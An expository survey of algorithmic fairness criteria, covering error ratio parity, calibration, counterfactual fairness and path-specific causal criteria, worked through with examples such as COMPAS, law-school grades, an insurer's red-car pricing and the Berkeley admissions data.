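Hellman starts from the difference between belief and action. A juror who is 75 percent sure that a defendant punched someone should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil suit. The belief is the same in both cases, but the verdicts differ because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal, while the two possible mistakes in a civil suit are about equally bad. Hellman argues that predictive parity helps people know what to believe, whereas fairness usually concerns what they do.

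The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Airport security strikes the opposite balance, searching many harmless travelers to avoid missing one terrorist. Hellman observes that one can state such a policy either as a required level of confidence or as a ratio between false positives and false negatives. If courts demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants but only a balance of probabilities for Black ones, they would clearly be discriminating. Hellman argues that applying Blackstone's ratio only to white defendants would equally be discrimination.

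Hellman therefore proposes error ratio parity, which requires the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate to be the same in every group. For COMPAS in Broward County, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as if the court worried more about releasing dangerous Black defendants and more about detaining harmless white ones. The criterion is weaker than equalized odds, since an algorithm could make both errors twice as often in one group and still satisfy it. (Lazar and Stone, by contrast, do object to lower accuracy for disadvantaged groups.)

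According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King derive a similar measure from a duty to care equally about every group. The mistakes people are willing to risk can reveal whom they care about. A court that readily risked detaining harmless members of one group, but tried hard to avoid this in another, would seem to care less about the first. Babic and Johnson King treat a difference in the ratio as prima facie evidence of unfairness, which further facts may overturn.

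Another argument concerns people who differ from their group but cannot show it. Two defendants may be equally unlikely to reoffend, but one has a steady job and a settled home and the other has neither. The second gets a higher score because many neighbors who also lack these things are more dangerous. That score may be calibrated, because it is right on average for people with such records. But poverty and exclusion tend to leave people with records that count against them, so harmless people in marginalized groups will more often look dangerous. Fleisher notes that Grant's interpretation of equalized odds brings it close to luck egalitarianism, a family of views on which people should not be worse off through bad luck.

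This argument gives some reason to measure errors against a person's real chance of reoffending rather than against whether they later reoffended. A false positive is then someone whose real risk was below the threshold but whom the algorithm rated above it. Under this definition, Hedden's example of the coins and rooms does not count against equalized odds. The coins' labels are accurate, so the algorithm puts everybody on the correct side of the threshold, and both error rates are zero in both rooms. But nobody can observe a defendant's real risk, so auditors cannot calculate these rates from court records.

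### One threshold, unequal errors

The ordinary error rates depend partly on how risk is spread within each group, which is the problem of infra-marginality mentioned earlier. Suppose a judge has 100 green and 100 blue defendants with exactly correct risk scores, and detains everyone whose risk of a new arrest is above 0.5, whatever their group.

| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants below the threshold | 80 with a risk of 0.2 | 60 with a risk of 0.1 |
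| Defendants above the threshold | 20 with a risk of 0.7 | 40 with a risk of 0.6 |
| Expected number with a new arrest if all were released | 16 + 14 = 30 | 6 + 24 = 30 |
| False positive rate | 6/70 = 9% | 16/70 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 16/30 = 53% | 6/30 = 20% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 0.16 | 1.14 |

The base rates are equal, and the judge weighs the two errors the same way for everyone. Yet the error ratio is about seven times as high for blue defendants. To equalize the false positive rates, the judge could detain 12 or 13 green defendants whose risk is only 0.2, which would harm them without helping any blue defendant. Or the judge could release 25 of the 40 blue defendants whose risk is 0.6.

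This is a serious problem for using the ratio to measure how much a court cares about each group. Hellman accepts the point. Blackstone's ratio applies to people against whom the evidence is equally strong, but a group's error rates are calculated over people with both strong and weak evidence against them. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met, a fair court would free far more of them than it would if they had arrested only likely offenders.

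The example assumes that each defendant's score is their real risk. If a score of 0.6 were instead the average for 20 blue defendants with a real risk of 0.3 and 20 with a real risk of 0.9, the judge would be detaining 20 people whose real risk was below the threshold. The argument about people who cannot show that they differ from their group would then apply in full.

### Whether unequal error rates wrong anyone

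Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that a fair procedure uses its threshold to give proper weight to the interests of each person it puts at risk of a mistake. If correct decisions do no harm, a needless detention does harm c, and a mistaken release does harm d, detaining someone does less harm on average when their risk is above c/(c + d). If a needless detention is three times as harmful as a mistaken release, the threshold is 0.75. Long allows a higher threshold for Black defendants if detention does them or their communities more harm. But a difference in base rates is no reason to change the threshold, because base rates do not appear in the formula.

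Long tests the idea on a teacher who grades two sections of a course, each with 30 papers.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| B grades given | 10 | 20 |
| B grades given to papers that deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers wrongly given a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to suffer this mistake as an equally good student in Section 1. Long replies that 20 percent of B grades are wrong in both sections, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the other one. Long argues that if a difference between groups gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, then nobody can complain of unfairness on that basis, and the difference alone does not make the procedure unfair.

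The 20 percent figure does not support this argument, because it is the chance that a B is wrong, while Filbert is complaining about the chance that an A paper gets a B. If the teacher graded every paper by the same standard, and the A papers in Section 2 were closer to the borderline, then Filbert's paper would have received a B in either section. Long would then be right that Filbert has no complaint about his section. But if the teacher expected worse work from Section 2 and graded it more harshly, the numbers could be the same, and Filbert would have good reason to prefer Section 1. By Long's figures, an A was also correct for 18 of 20 papers in Section 1 but only 6 of 10 in Section 2, so the grades are not fully calibrated. The example shows that unequal error rates need not wrong anyone, but whether they do depends on how the teacher graded. Patty and Penn (2023) identify conditions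 under which equal error rates amount to envy-freeness, meaning that nobody would prefer to trade places with someone else.

Long also explains why equal error rates seem obviously fair. Suppose 150 people are known to be short enough for a caving trip, but 30 must stay behind. A fair lottery gives each person a one in five chance of missing out, so men and women miss out at equal rates. But a court doesn't know which defendants are harmless, so it cannot hold a lottery among them.

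Some defenders of equal treatment have therefore turned from group rates to the risks that individuals face. Hellman cites the moral principle of equal protection, defended by Di Bello and O'Neil, that everyone should face an equal risk of mistaken conviction. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that equal protection avoids many of the counterexamples to equalized odds but conflicts with moral intuition in other cases, such as when the protected trait influences the feature used for prediction, so the paper reformulates the principle in causal terms.

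### Detention and offers of help

How much an error matters depends on what happens to the person. A false positive in a bail hearing may put a harmless person in jail. Fleisher discusses philosopher Clinton Castro's case of a court that uses similar predictions to hand out a limited number of vouchers for free anger management counseling. Men are more likely than women to commit violent crimes while on bail, so with a calibrated but imperfect score, a larger share of harmless men than of harmless women get vouchers. An offer of free counseling does not seem to wrong a harmless man. Castro thinks it would be unfair to lower the standard for women just to make the false positive rates match.

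Long imagines using COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. To equalize false positive rates, officials would have to set a higher threshold for Black defendants, and so deny some of them money that white defendants with the same risk would get. The people with most reason to complain would be the false negatives, who needed help and did not get it. With the Broward County scores, false negatives would be more common among white defendants. The same scores could therefore be objectionable to Black defendants when used for detention and to white defendants when used for support.

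Loi and co-authors conclude that different criteria are necessary for fairness in different settings. They consider equal error rates necessary when a school gives cash to pupils who would otherwise drop out. Fleisher replies that a school might direct more of the money to Black pupils to redress past wrongs. Error rates would then differ between groups, but Fleisher thinks the program would still be fair. This reply depends on accepting affirmative action, but Fleisher argues that one can construct similar counterexamples in almost any setting.

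### What an auditor may infer

Hellman and Fleisher both treat unequal errors as a reason to suspect unfairness rather than as unfairness itself. On Fleisher's account, an auditor uses the relevant moral principles and what is known about the setting to work out what results a fair system would produce, then investigates if the actual results differ. Further facts can cancel or outweigh the evidence of unfairness. If base rates differ between groups and the score is calibrated, even a well-designed algorithm will have unequal error rates, so they are weak evidence of a flaw in its design.

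A gap in error rates may still be evidence about the institution that uses the algorithm. Fleisher considers the false positive rates in Broward County stronger evidence than the calibration of the scores, because they show who bears the burden of needless detention, and because the difference in arrest rates probably reflects earlier injustice. Hellman concludes from such a gap that officials should spend more on checking whether the data are accurate, and should hesitate to use even accurate data if doing so would compound an earlier wrong. A parole board would compound a wrong if it held prisoners longer because they had been abused as children, even if such abuse did predict reoffending.

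If error rates differ between groups by more than chance would explain, at least one of three things is true: the groups face different thresholds, the scores are miscalibrated for some group, or the scores are distributed differently within the groups. An auditor can check the thresholds and calibration directly. If the distributions differ, the auditor still has to find out whether the cause is people's conduct, the way officials recorded it, or poorer information about one group.

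Statistics alone may not settle whether a score is fair. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases in which score, outcome and protected trait have the same joint distribution. In one, the best score uses the protected trait itself, or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses only wealth, which directly affects whether people repay and happens to differ between groups. No test based on those three variables can distinguish the cases, although the first looks much more like discrimination. Equal error rates do not prove fairness either, because people may, for example, have lacked a fair chance to become qualified. That chance is part of the principle of substantive equality of opportunity, which *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, by Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, discusses.

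Equalizing the error rates also may not fix whatever caused them to differ. Fleisher warns against "news management", meaning changing the evidence of a problem without changing the problem. Broward County could have equalized its false positive rates by raising white defendants' scores, but the same 805 Black defendants with no new arrest would still have been rated higher risk. By contrast, collecting rent records for the blue loan applicants would let the lender recognize most of the reliable borrowers it had been turning away.

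## The view that a protected trait must make no difference to the result

A person who accuses a lender of discrimination usually means that the lender treated them worse because of their race or sex. Calibration and equalized odds do not test for this directly. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) turns the complaint into a criterion by requiring that changing a person's protected trait in the causal model does not change the prediction about them.

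Anthis and Veitch (2023) say in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that it is intuitive to require that a protected trait make no difference to the result, and that the American legal system also reflects this standard. They add that the standard is of limited use because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person with a different race. That outcome has to be estimated with a causal model.

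### The definition and the three steps

The model contains the protected trait A, the person's other recorded features X, and background variables U, which cover everything else that influences the recorded ones. Nobody observes the background variables, and none of the recorded variables cause them. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and trait a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

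for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the trait. The subscript A←a′ means setting the trait to a′ and recalculating everything that depends on it. Both sides have the same facts after the bar, so both concern the same person, once as they are and once as they would have been.

The calculation follows a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first step, abduction, infers the person's background variables from their record. The second, action, changes the trait and keeps the background variables fixed. The third, prediction, recalculates whatever the trait influences, including the algorithm's output. The record often does not determine the background variables exactly, in which case the first step assigns probabilities to a range of possible values.

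The criterion protects each individual, whereas a weaker causal rule might require only that the trait make no difference on average. An algorithm could satisfy the weaker rule by harming half of the people because of their race and favoring the other half to the same degree. Some critics doubt that race can be a cause, but Kusner and colleagues treat a change of race as shorthand for a large number of more specific changes.

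### The red car

An insurer wants to charge drivers according to their risk of accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents, and they also like red cars. People of one race (A = 1) like red cars more than others do, but they drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents. Let U be a driver's aggressiveness and X = A + U the redness of the car. The expected cost of accidents is $100 × U.

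Ana has A = 1 and X = 3, so her U must be 2. If we change A to 0 and keep U at 2, X becomes 2. Ben has A = 0 and a car as red as Ana's.

| | Ana | Ana, had A been 0 | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redness of car, X | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Aggressiveness, U | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Expected accident cost | $200 | $200 | $300 |
| Price from the car alone, $100 × X | $300 | $200 | $300 |
| Price from car and race, $100 × (X − A) | $200 | $200 | $300 |

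A price can be unfair even if it ignores race, and fair even if it uses race. The first price ignores race, yet Ana pays $100 more than she would have paid with a different race. The second price uses race, but changing Ana's race would not change it, because subtracting A removes the part of the car's redness that comes from race and leaves the part that comes from aggression.

Ana and Ben have equally red cars but pay different prices under the second rule. Race is the only recorded difference between them, so this would look like discrimination to someone comparing their files. But Ben had no racial leaning toward red cars, so he must be more aggressive than Ana to have bought one that red. His price therefore doesn't show what Ana would pay if only her race were different.

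The insurer can find the fair price without knowing the equations. Kusner and colleagues prove that in a linear model of this form, an ordinary regression of accident costs on both car and race produces it. A regression on the car alone does not produce the fair price. If the two races are equally numerous and U has a variance of 1, an insurer using that regression charges $80 per unit of redness, and Ana pays $80 more because of her race.

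But including race as an input does not always make a predictor fair. In the second example, a city uses arrest records to predict crime. Race influences where people live because housing is segregated, and heavier policing in some neighborhoods leads to more arrests there. Suppose again that X = A + U, where X is now the neighborhood, and that recorded arrests follow Y = 2U + X. The best prediction from X and A is then 3U + A, which changes by 1 when race changes. A fair predictor could use only the part that depends on U. More generally, a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the trait does not influence, directly or indirectly.

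### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The records included each student's race, sex, grade-point average (GPA) before law school, score on the LSAT entrance exam and average grade in the first year of law school, which they wanted to predict. They believed that race and sex had biased all three academic measures, so they built two fair predictors instead of using any of the measures unadjusted.

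The first, Fair K, assumes that a hidden factor called knowledge influences all three measures and is independent of race and sex. It estimates each student's knowledge and predicts from that alone. The second, Fair Add, assumes that GPA and LSAT scores each consist of an amount due to race and sex plus a personal remainder. If the model predicts a GPA of 3.0 from a student's race and sex, and the student's actual GPA is 3.4, the remainder is 0.4. Fair Add predicts from these remainders alone. The researchers trained every predictor on 80 percent of the students and tested it on the rest.

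| Predictor | What it uses | Error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Race, sex, GPA, LSAT | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Remainders of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors' errors were 5 and 6 percent larger than the full predictor's. These figures may overstate the loss of accuracy, because the errors are measured against first-year grades that Kusner and colleagues themselves consider biased. Some of the increase in error arises because the fair predictors reproduce that bias less closely.

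They tested the two ordinary predictors for counterfactual fairness by generating artificial students from the model with hidden knowledge, changing their race or sex, and comparing the predictions. Changing race shifted the predictions of both, but those of the unaware predictor shifted less. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had hardly any influence on GPA or LSAT scores in the fitted model. As they acknowledge, this test assumes the model is correct, so it cannot establish whether real students have a single factor called knowledge that is independent of race.

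### Outcomes that already contain discrimination

Even a perfect predictor can violate counterfactual fairness. Suppose some employers refuse to hire people of one race, and people without jobs more often default on loans. Race is then a cause of default. A lender that predicted every default correctly would treat some applicants as worse risks because of the employers' prejudice, which counterfactual fairness forbids. To satisfy the criterion, the lender would have to base its predictions on things the prejudice had not affected, such as qualifications.

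This is probably the best reason to prefer the criterion to those in the previous two sections, which take the recorded outcome as the standard of correctness. It also explains why the criteria conflict. In *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, Beigang (2023) proves that under certain conditions a counterfactually fair algorithm must violate both equalized odds and predictive parity.

But the applicant's risk of default is real, whoever is to blame for it. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, asks whether a lender helps a business owner by granting a loan when prejudiced customers may ruin the business. Silva, who proposed the criterion with three others, answers that failure is more likely but not certain, and that a lender can still use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases. Silva adds that the borrower need not bear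 most of the loss. Governments or charities could share it, and a university could let struggling students move quickly to a program that suits them better. This answer is reasonable where such help exists, but elsewhere a counterfactually fair loan may leave the borrower in debt.

Another objection, from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, is that the criterion may underrate people who succeed despite a disadvantage. They imagine a law-school applicant who did well despite a disability that halves the time available for study. This applicant is probably exceptional, but the calculation might treat them as an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies that a predictor can combine the scores a person would get with and without the disability. Suppose two applicants both score 160. The first has the disability and would have scored 170 without it. The second doesn't have it and would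 have scored 150 with it. Averaging each applicant's two scores gives 165 and 155, so the first ranks higher.

How much higher depends on the model's estimate of how much the disability lowers scores. If only exceptional people with the disability apply to law school, their scores will be similar to everyone else's, so an estimate based on applicants will be too low. Silva's reply gets the order right but does not solve this problem.

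### Causal relevance fairness

Beigang (2020) argues in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* that counterfactual fairness forbids too much. A transport department might predict applicants' accident rates from their driving ability before issuing licenses. Severe visual impairment, which is a disability and therefore a protected trait, makes people worse drivers. An impaired applicant would have had a lower predicted accident rate without the impairment, so the department violates counterfactual fairness. Yet it seems fair to consider how well people can drive, and if it is, counterfactual fairness is not necessary for fairness.

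Beigang traces the problem to the idea of discrimination behind the criterion. On the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's account, discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a perceived difference. This isn't always wrong, but it is when it fails to respect the person, either by denying their equal moral worth or by failing to treat them as an individual. Beigang's example is a landlord who assumes from an applicant's religion that they won't pay the rent, and disregards their secure job and good references. The landlord gives too much weight to religion and too little to the applicant's own choices.

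Causal relevance fairness therefore limits a trait's influence on a prediction to its influence on the outcome. It requires that α_Ŷ ≤ α_Y, where α_Y is the difference the trait makes to a given person's probability of the outcome and α_Ŷ is the difference it makes to the prediction. If an impairment raises someone's chance of an accident by 15 percentage points, it may raise the predicted chance by at most 15 points. The inequality assumes that a higher prediction is worse for the person, so it must be reversed for an outcome such as repayment. When a trait has no effect on the outcome, it must not affect the prediction either, and the two criteria coincide.

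The weaker rule works well for the eyesight case but badly for the loan case. If prejudiced employers make default more likely among people of one race, then race affects default, and the rule lets the lender take full account of that effect. Beigang believes that race is causally irrelevant in most of the striking cases, and cites findings that differences in crime rates between ethnic groups disappear after adjusting for socioeconomic factors. But those findings show only that ethnicity has no effect apart from these factors. If ethnicity influences people's incomes and neighborhoods, it may still influence crime through them, just as visual impairment influences accidents through driving ability. Permitting the licensing decision while forbidding the lending decision requires judging each causal route from trait to outcome separately, as path-specific criteria do.

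### Whether the criterion is demographic parity in disguise

In the red-car example, aggressiveness has the same distribution in both races, and so do prices based on it. The fair price therefore also satisfies demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are equivalent in general, although researchers often praise counterfactual fairness as subtle and dismiss demographic parity as crude.

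The first half of their argument is that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. A counterfactually fair predictor relies on background variables, which are independent of the protected trait, so its predictions must also be independent of the trait. Silva accepts this for the simplest models but not in general, because a trait can be correlated with things it doesn't cause. Suppose members of one ethnic group more often have parents without savings, and in the causal model the parents' savings are not an effect of the applicant's own ethnicity. A lender could use those savings and be counterfactually fair while approving a smaller share of applicants from that group.

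Rosenblatt and Witter also show that a trivial change can make any predictor that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. They treat the predictor's output as a background variable and define a new predictor that returns it. Changing the trait does not change the new predictor's output, because the trait has no influence on background variables in this model.

The lender in the earlier example could approve all ten green applicants with scores of 0.8 and draw ten of the fifteen blue ones by lot. The proof would turn each approval into a background variable, and the lender would count as fair. But a blue applicant with a score of 0.8 had only a two in three chance of a loan and, if color doesn't influence scores, would have been certain of one had they been green. Silva argues that the mistake is to treat a mathematical construct as a real cause. Rosenblatt and Witter concede that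 when a causal model is already given, a predictor that meets demographic parity may not be counterfactually fair. This gives up most of what makes the second half interesting, since counterfactual fairness is only useful with a model that someone has reason to believe.

Silva's own counterexample goes deeper. With numbers added, it might run as follows. Test scores average 100 in one group and 90 in another, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. A predictor subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by 10, which gives both groups the same spread of predictions if their scores follow the same bell curve. Someone in the first group who scored 110 gets a prediction of 1. What they would have got in the second group depends on how closely a person's score in one group would match their score in the other:

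| Correlation between a person's two possible scores | Expected score in the second group | Expected prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 90 | 0 |

Only the first row is counterfactually fair. All three rows fit the same records, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups, and no experiment could reveal the correlation either. The equation X = A + U assumes a correlation of 1, since the same U applies whatever the person's race. This assumption makes the two criteria coincide for the red car.

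Counterfactual fairness is more closely connected to a stricter kind of parity, demographic parity among people with the same hidden ability. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, prove that the two are equivalent in their model. They assume that ability can be worked out from the recorded data, and that changing a person's trait also gives them a fresh draw of luck. Their best fair predictor ranks each student against others of the same gender and ability, then averages the grades predicted for that rank across the genders. If the groups are equally large, a girl with a predicted grade of 14 and a boy of the same ability and rank with a predicted grade of 16 both get 15.

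Ordinary demographic parity offers no such protection within a group. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a university could satisfy it even if the only women it admitted were those who had faced fewer barriers.

Rosenblatt and Witter also reran the law-school experiment, adding two simple methods that achieve demographic parity without a causal model. One standardizes predictions within each group of the same race and sex, and the other converts a student's rank within the group into the same rank in the whole population. Their errors were 0.919 and 0.921, lower than the hidden-knowledge method's 0.936. The method based on remainders had an even lower error, 0.908, but its predictions differed clearly between groups.

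The simple methods also keep everyone in the same order within their group, while the causal methods considerably changed the order of a sample of 40 Black men. Rosenblatt and Witter think a fair method should preserve the order, because a person who does better than another under the same unfair conditions should also do better if those conditions were removed. Silva replies that methods using different information will rank people differently, especially when grades are as hard to predict as these. In Silva's test, even the ranking from the full regression was a poor match for the ranking by actual grades, which weakens the case for preserving that ranking.

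### When nobody knows the causal model

Every verdict so far has depended on a causal model that somebody supplied. Kusner and colleagues admit that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, and call such models provisional. Even the arrows between variables are hard to settle. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) note that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10^18 different graphs. They propose using a search algorithm to find many plausible graphs and reporting how much the verdict varies among them.

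In a simulation with three variables, 100 resamplings of the data produced 327 candidate graphs. Adding the assumption that neither of the other variables could cause the protected trait reduced the number to 109, and cut the average variance of a logistic regression's scores across the counterfactuals from 0.0126 to 0.0006. Real problems, however, usually have more than three variables.

In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) introduce a neural network of the same name that does not require the user to supply a causal graph. They trained it on data from about 1.5 million artificial causal models. For each model, they generated a biased data set, then removed the arrows leaving the protected trait and generated the outcomes again. The network learned to predict these fair outcomes from the biased data. A user gives it a new data set and identifies the protected trait, and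 it makes predictions without further training.

On the law-school data, the average effect of race on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01, and changing a person's race changed their predicted probability by less than 0.05. FairPFN was about as accurate as an unconstrained predictor. However, Robertson and colleagues had to assume a causal graph for the law-school data to calculate these effects. Removing the effect of race also made the predictions more closely correlated with sex. FairPFN handles only one protected trait, which must have two values and not be caused by anything else in the model. When these conditions fail, it behaves like an ordinary classifier.

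Training specifically on fair outcomes seems to matter. Liu and Khalil (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, tested TabPFN, a related network that was also trained using artificial causal models, but not for fairness. They found that its improvements in fairness were moderate and inconsistent.

In Silva's test-score example, the same data fit both a fair model and an unfair one, so no amount of training can determine which is correct. FairPFN has to favor some explanations, and it favors those that were common among its artificial models, which tend to be simple. The user no longer has to state any causal assumptions. But FairPFN's assumptions are harder to challenge than an arrow in the law-school graph, because they are built into the procedure that generated its training data.

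## The view that only some causal routes from a protected trait are unfair

To apply a path-specific criterion, an analyst draws a causal graph, sorts the routes from the protected trait to the result into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and restricts only the unacceptable ones. Such criteria can allow a licensing office to consider poor eyesight and still forbid a lender to consider the effects of employers' prejudice.

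### The Berkeley admissions

In the fall of 1973, 12,763 people applied for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44.2 percent of the 8,442 men and 34.6 percent of the 4,321 women, according to Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined the gap in *Science* in 1975 by comparing men and women within each department. The statistical software R includes the counts for the six largest departments:

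| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments but at a lower rate overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Half of the men applied to departments A or B, which admitted most of their applicants, while only 7 percent of the women did. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell concluded that the admissions committees had shown no pattern of discrimination, and blamed the gap on social pressures that steered women toward departments that were hard to get into.

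The usual causal graph of Berkeley's admissions has a direct arrow from sex to admission and a route from sex through choice of department to admission. Whether Berkeley treated women unfairly then depends on whether the route through department is unfair. The admissions violate counterfactual fairness, because changing a woman's sex in this graph would change her likely department and so her chance of admission. If only the direct arrow is objectionable, the committees seem not to have treated women unfairly, and *Fair Enough?* (2023) concludes that there was no direct discrimination. Kusner and colleagues added a path-dependent version of counterfactual fairness, their own criterion, in an appendix, with Berkeley in mind.

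To isolate the direct arrow, Judea Pearl imagined that the women keep their choice of department but change the sex on their application forms. The average change in their chance of admission is called the natural direct effect. If no unrecorded factor influences both department and admission, it equals

Σ_d [P(admitted | d, man) − P(admitted | d, woman)] × P(d | woman),

where d runs over the departments. At the men's rates, the 1,835 women in the table would have won 555 places. They actually won 557, so the direct effect is close to zero and the route through department accounts for the whole gap of about 14 points.

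But this result averages out differences in both directions. Women got 22 more places in department A than they would have at the men's rates, 17 fewer in C and 15 fewer in E. Bhadane and colleagues warn that the natural direct effect can average out to zero in this way, and they test stricter criteria that allow no direct effect in any department. The answer also depends on whether the women's or the men's choices of department are held fixed. If the departments had admitted men at the women's rates, 52 percent of the men would have got in instead of 44.5, which gives women an advantage of 7 points, mainly because so many men applied to department A.

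The statistician William Kruskal raised a deeper problem in the 1970s. Suppose only strong women apply to a department, while half of its male applicants are weak. The committee admits 80 percent of the strong men, 20 percent of the weak men and 50 percent of the strong women. Half of each sex is admitted, so the overall rates do not show the discrimination against strong women. Bhadane and colleagues allowed for such unrecorded causes and found that the data are consistent with sex having no direct effect on admission, but also with it having one. By their formula, if everyone had applied to department A, being a woman could have changed the chance of admission there by anything from −84 to +80 percentage points. They conclude that the available data cannot settle whether the admissions were fair.

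### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, classify variables instead of whole routes. A resolving variable is one that the protected trait influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Department might be one in the Berkeley case. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if some route from the trait reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. A proxy is a variable, such as a person's name, that the trait influences and we think should not affect the prediction.

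These labels support two attitudes to the rest of the graph. A skeptic distrusts every route that no resolving variable justifies. Someone with what Kilbertus and colleagues call the benevolent viewpoint accepts every route that does not pass through a proxy. They disagree about routes that contain neither kind of variable, where the skeptic puts the burden of argument on whoever defends the route and the other puts it on whoever objects.

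A predictor R shows no proxy discrimination if P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′ of the proxy P. Here do(P = p) means setting the proxy to p by intervention, as a researcher does by changing the name on a résumé. Nobody can intervene on race in that way, which is one reason for stating the criterion in terms of proxies.

Their method for removing proxy discrimination can be tried on a lender that treats ZIP code as a proxy for race. Let A = 1 for Black applicants, P = 1 for residents of a neighborhood with few banks, and X be the credit score. Suppose that

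X = 700 − 40A − 30P + N,

where N covers everything else. Living in the neighborhood costs a person 30 points, and race costs 40 points by other routes, such as lower wages. The lender predicts with R = aP + bX.

1. Intervene on the proxy by setting P = p, which cuts the arrow from race to neighborhood.
2. Substitute the equation for X into the predictor, which gives R = (a − 30b)p + b(700 − 40A + N).
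3. Require that p make no difference, so a = 30b and R = b(X + 30P).
4. Choose b to fit the repayment data as well as possible.

The lender therefore adds 30 points to the credit score of everyone in the neighborhood. Deleting ZIP code from the inputs would not have worked, because the credit score would still include the 30-point penalty. The 40 points remain because the benevolent viewpoint permits them.

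The correction has to equal the causal effect of the neighborhood, which may differ from the gap in average scores between residents and other applicants. If 80 percent of residents and 20 percent of other applicants are Black, residents score 54 points lower on average, but 40 × 0.6 = 24 of those points come from race by other routes. A lender that added 54 points would therefore overcorrect by 24.

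Removing unresolved discrimination is harder. A credit score may mix influences that a skeptic accepts with others that the skeptic rejects. Kilbertus and colleagues show that a predictor without access to the protected trait generally cannot remove the rejected part without losing some of the accepted part. A predictor with access to the trait can subtract the rejected part alone. As with the insurer and the red cars, avoiding discrimination may require using race.

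### Limiting the effect along forbidden routes

Labeling whole variables is sometimes too crude. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, consider a construction agency where an applicant's sex affects hiring directly, through number of children and through a test of physical strength. They would forbid the direct route and the route through children but allow the route through the strength test, since the work requires strength. For an accounting job, they would forbid that route too.

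The effect along the forbidden routes compares two hypothetical outcomes for the same people, one with sex set to "man" on every route and one with it changed to "woman" on only the forbidden routes. A nicotine patch allows a similar separation, since it delivers nicotine without the smoke. Nabi and Shpitser fit the statistical model that makes the observed data most likely while keeping this effect between a lower limit ε_l and an upper limit ε_u. They describe the fitted model as a "fair world" as close as possible to the real one.

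They tried this on the Broward County data, allowing race to influence predicted reoffending through prior convictions but not directly. In an unrestricted model, the direct effect of race multiplied Black defendants' predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Limiting that figure to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 percent, while leaving race out altogether reduced it to 64.0 percent. They also approximated the COMPAS score itself, estimated a direct effect of 2.1, and called the tool severely discriminatory. That verdict depends heavily on their graph, which omits the answers about work, housing and family that COMPAS also uses. Their direct effect therefore includes any influence of race through those answers, and some people would consider part of that influence acceptable.

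The method has a further weakness when forbidden and allowed influences are correlated. Nabi and Shpitser note that in a linear regression, forcing the direct effect to zero amounts to dropping the trait. Suppose supervisors rate workers by the rule Y = M − 2A, where M is strength and A = 1 for women, and women average 1 point lower on strength. Women's ratings are then 3 points lower than men's on average, 2 directly and 1 through strength. If half of the workers are women and strength has a variance of 1 within each sex, a regression without sex gives strength a weight of 1.4 instead of 1. Women's predicted ratings are therefore 1.4 points lower on average, and 0.4 points of that gap come from the forbidden direct effect, which the regression partly attributes to strength.

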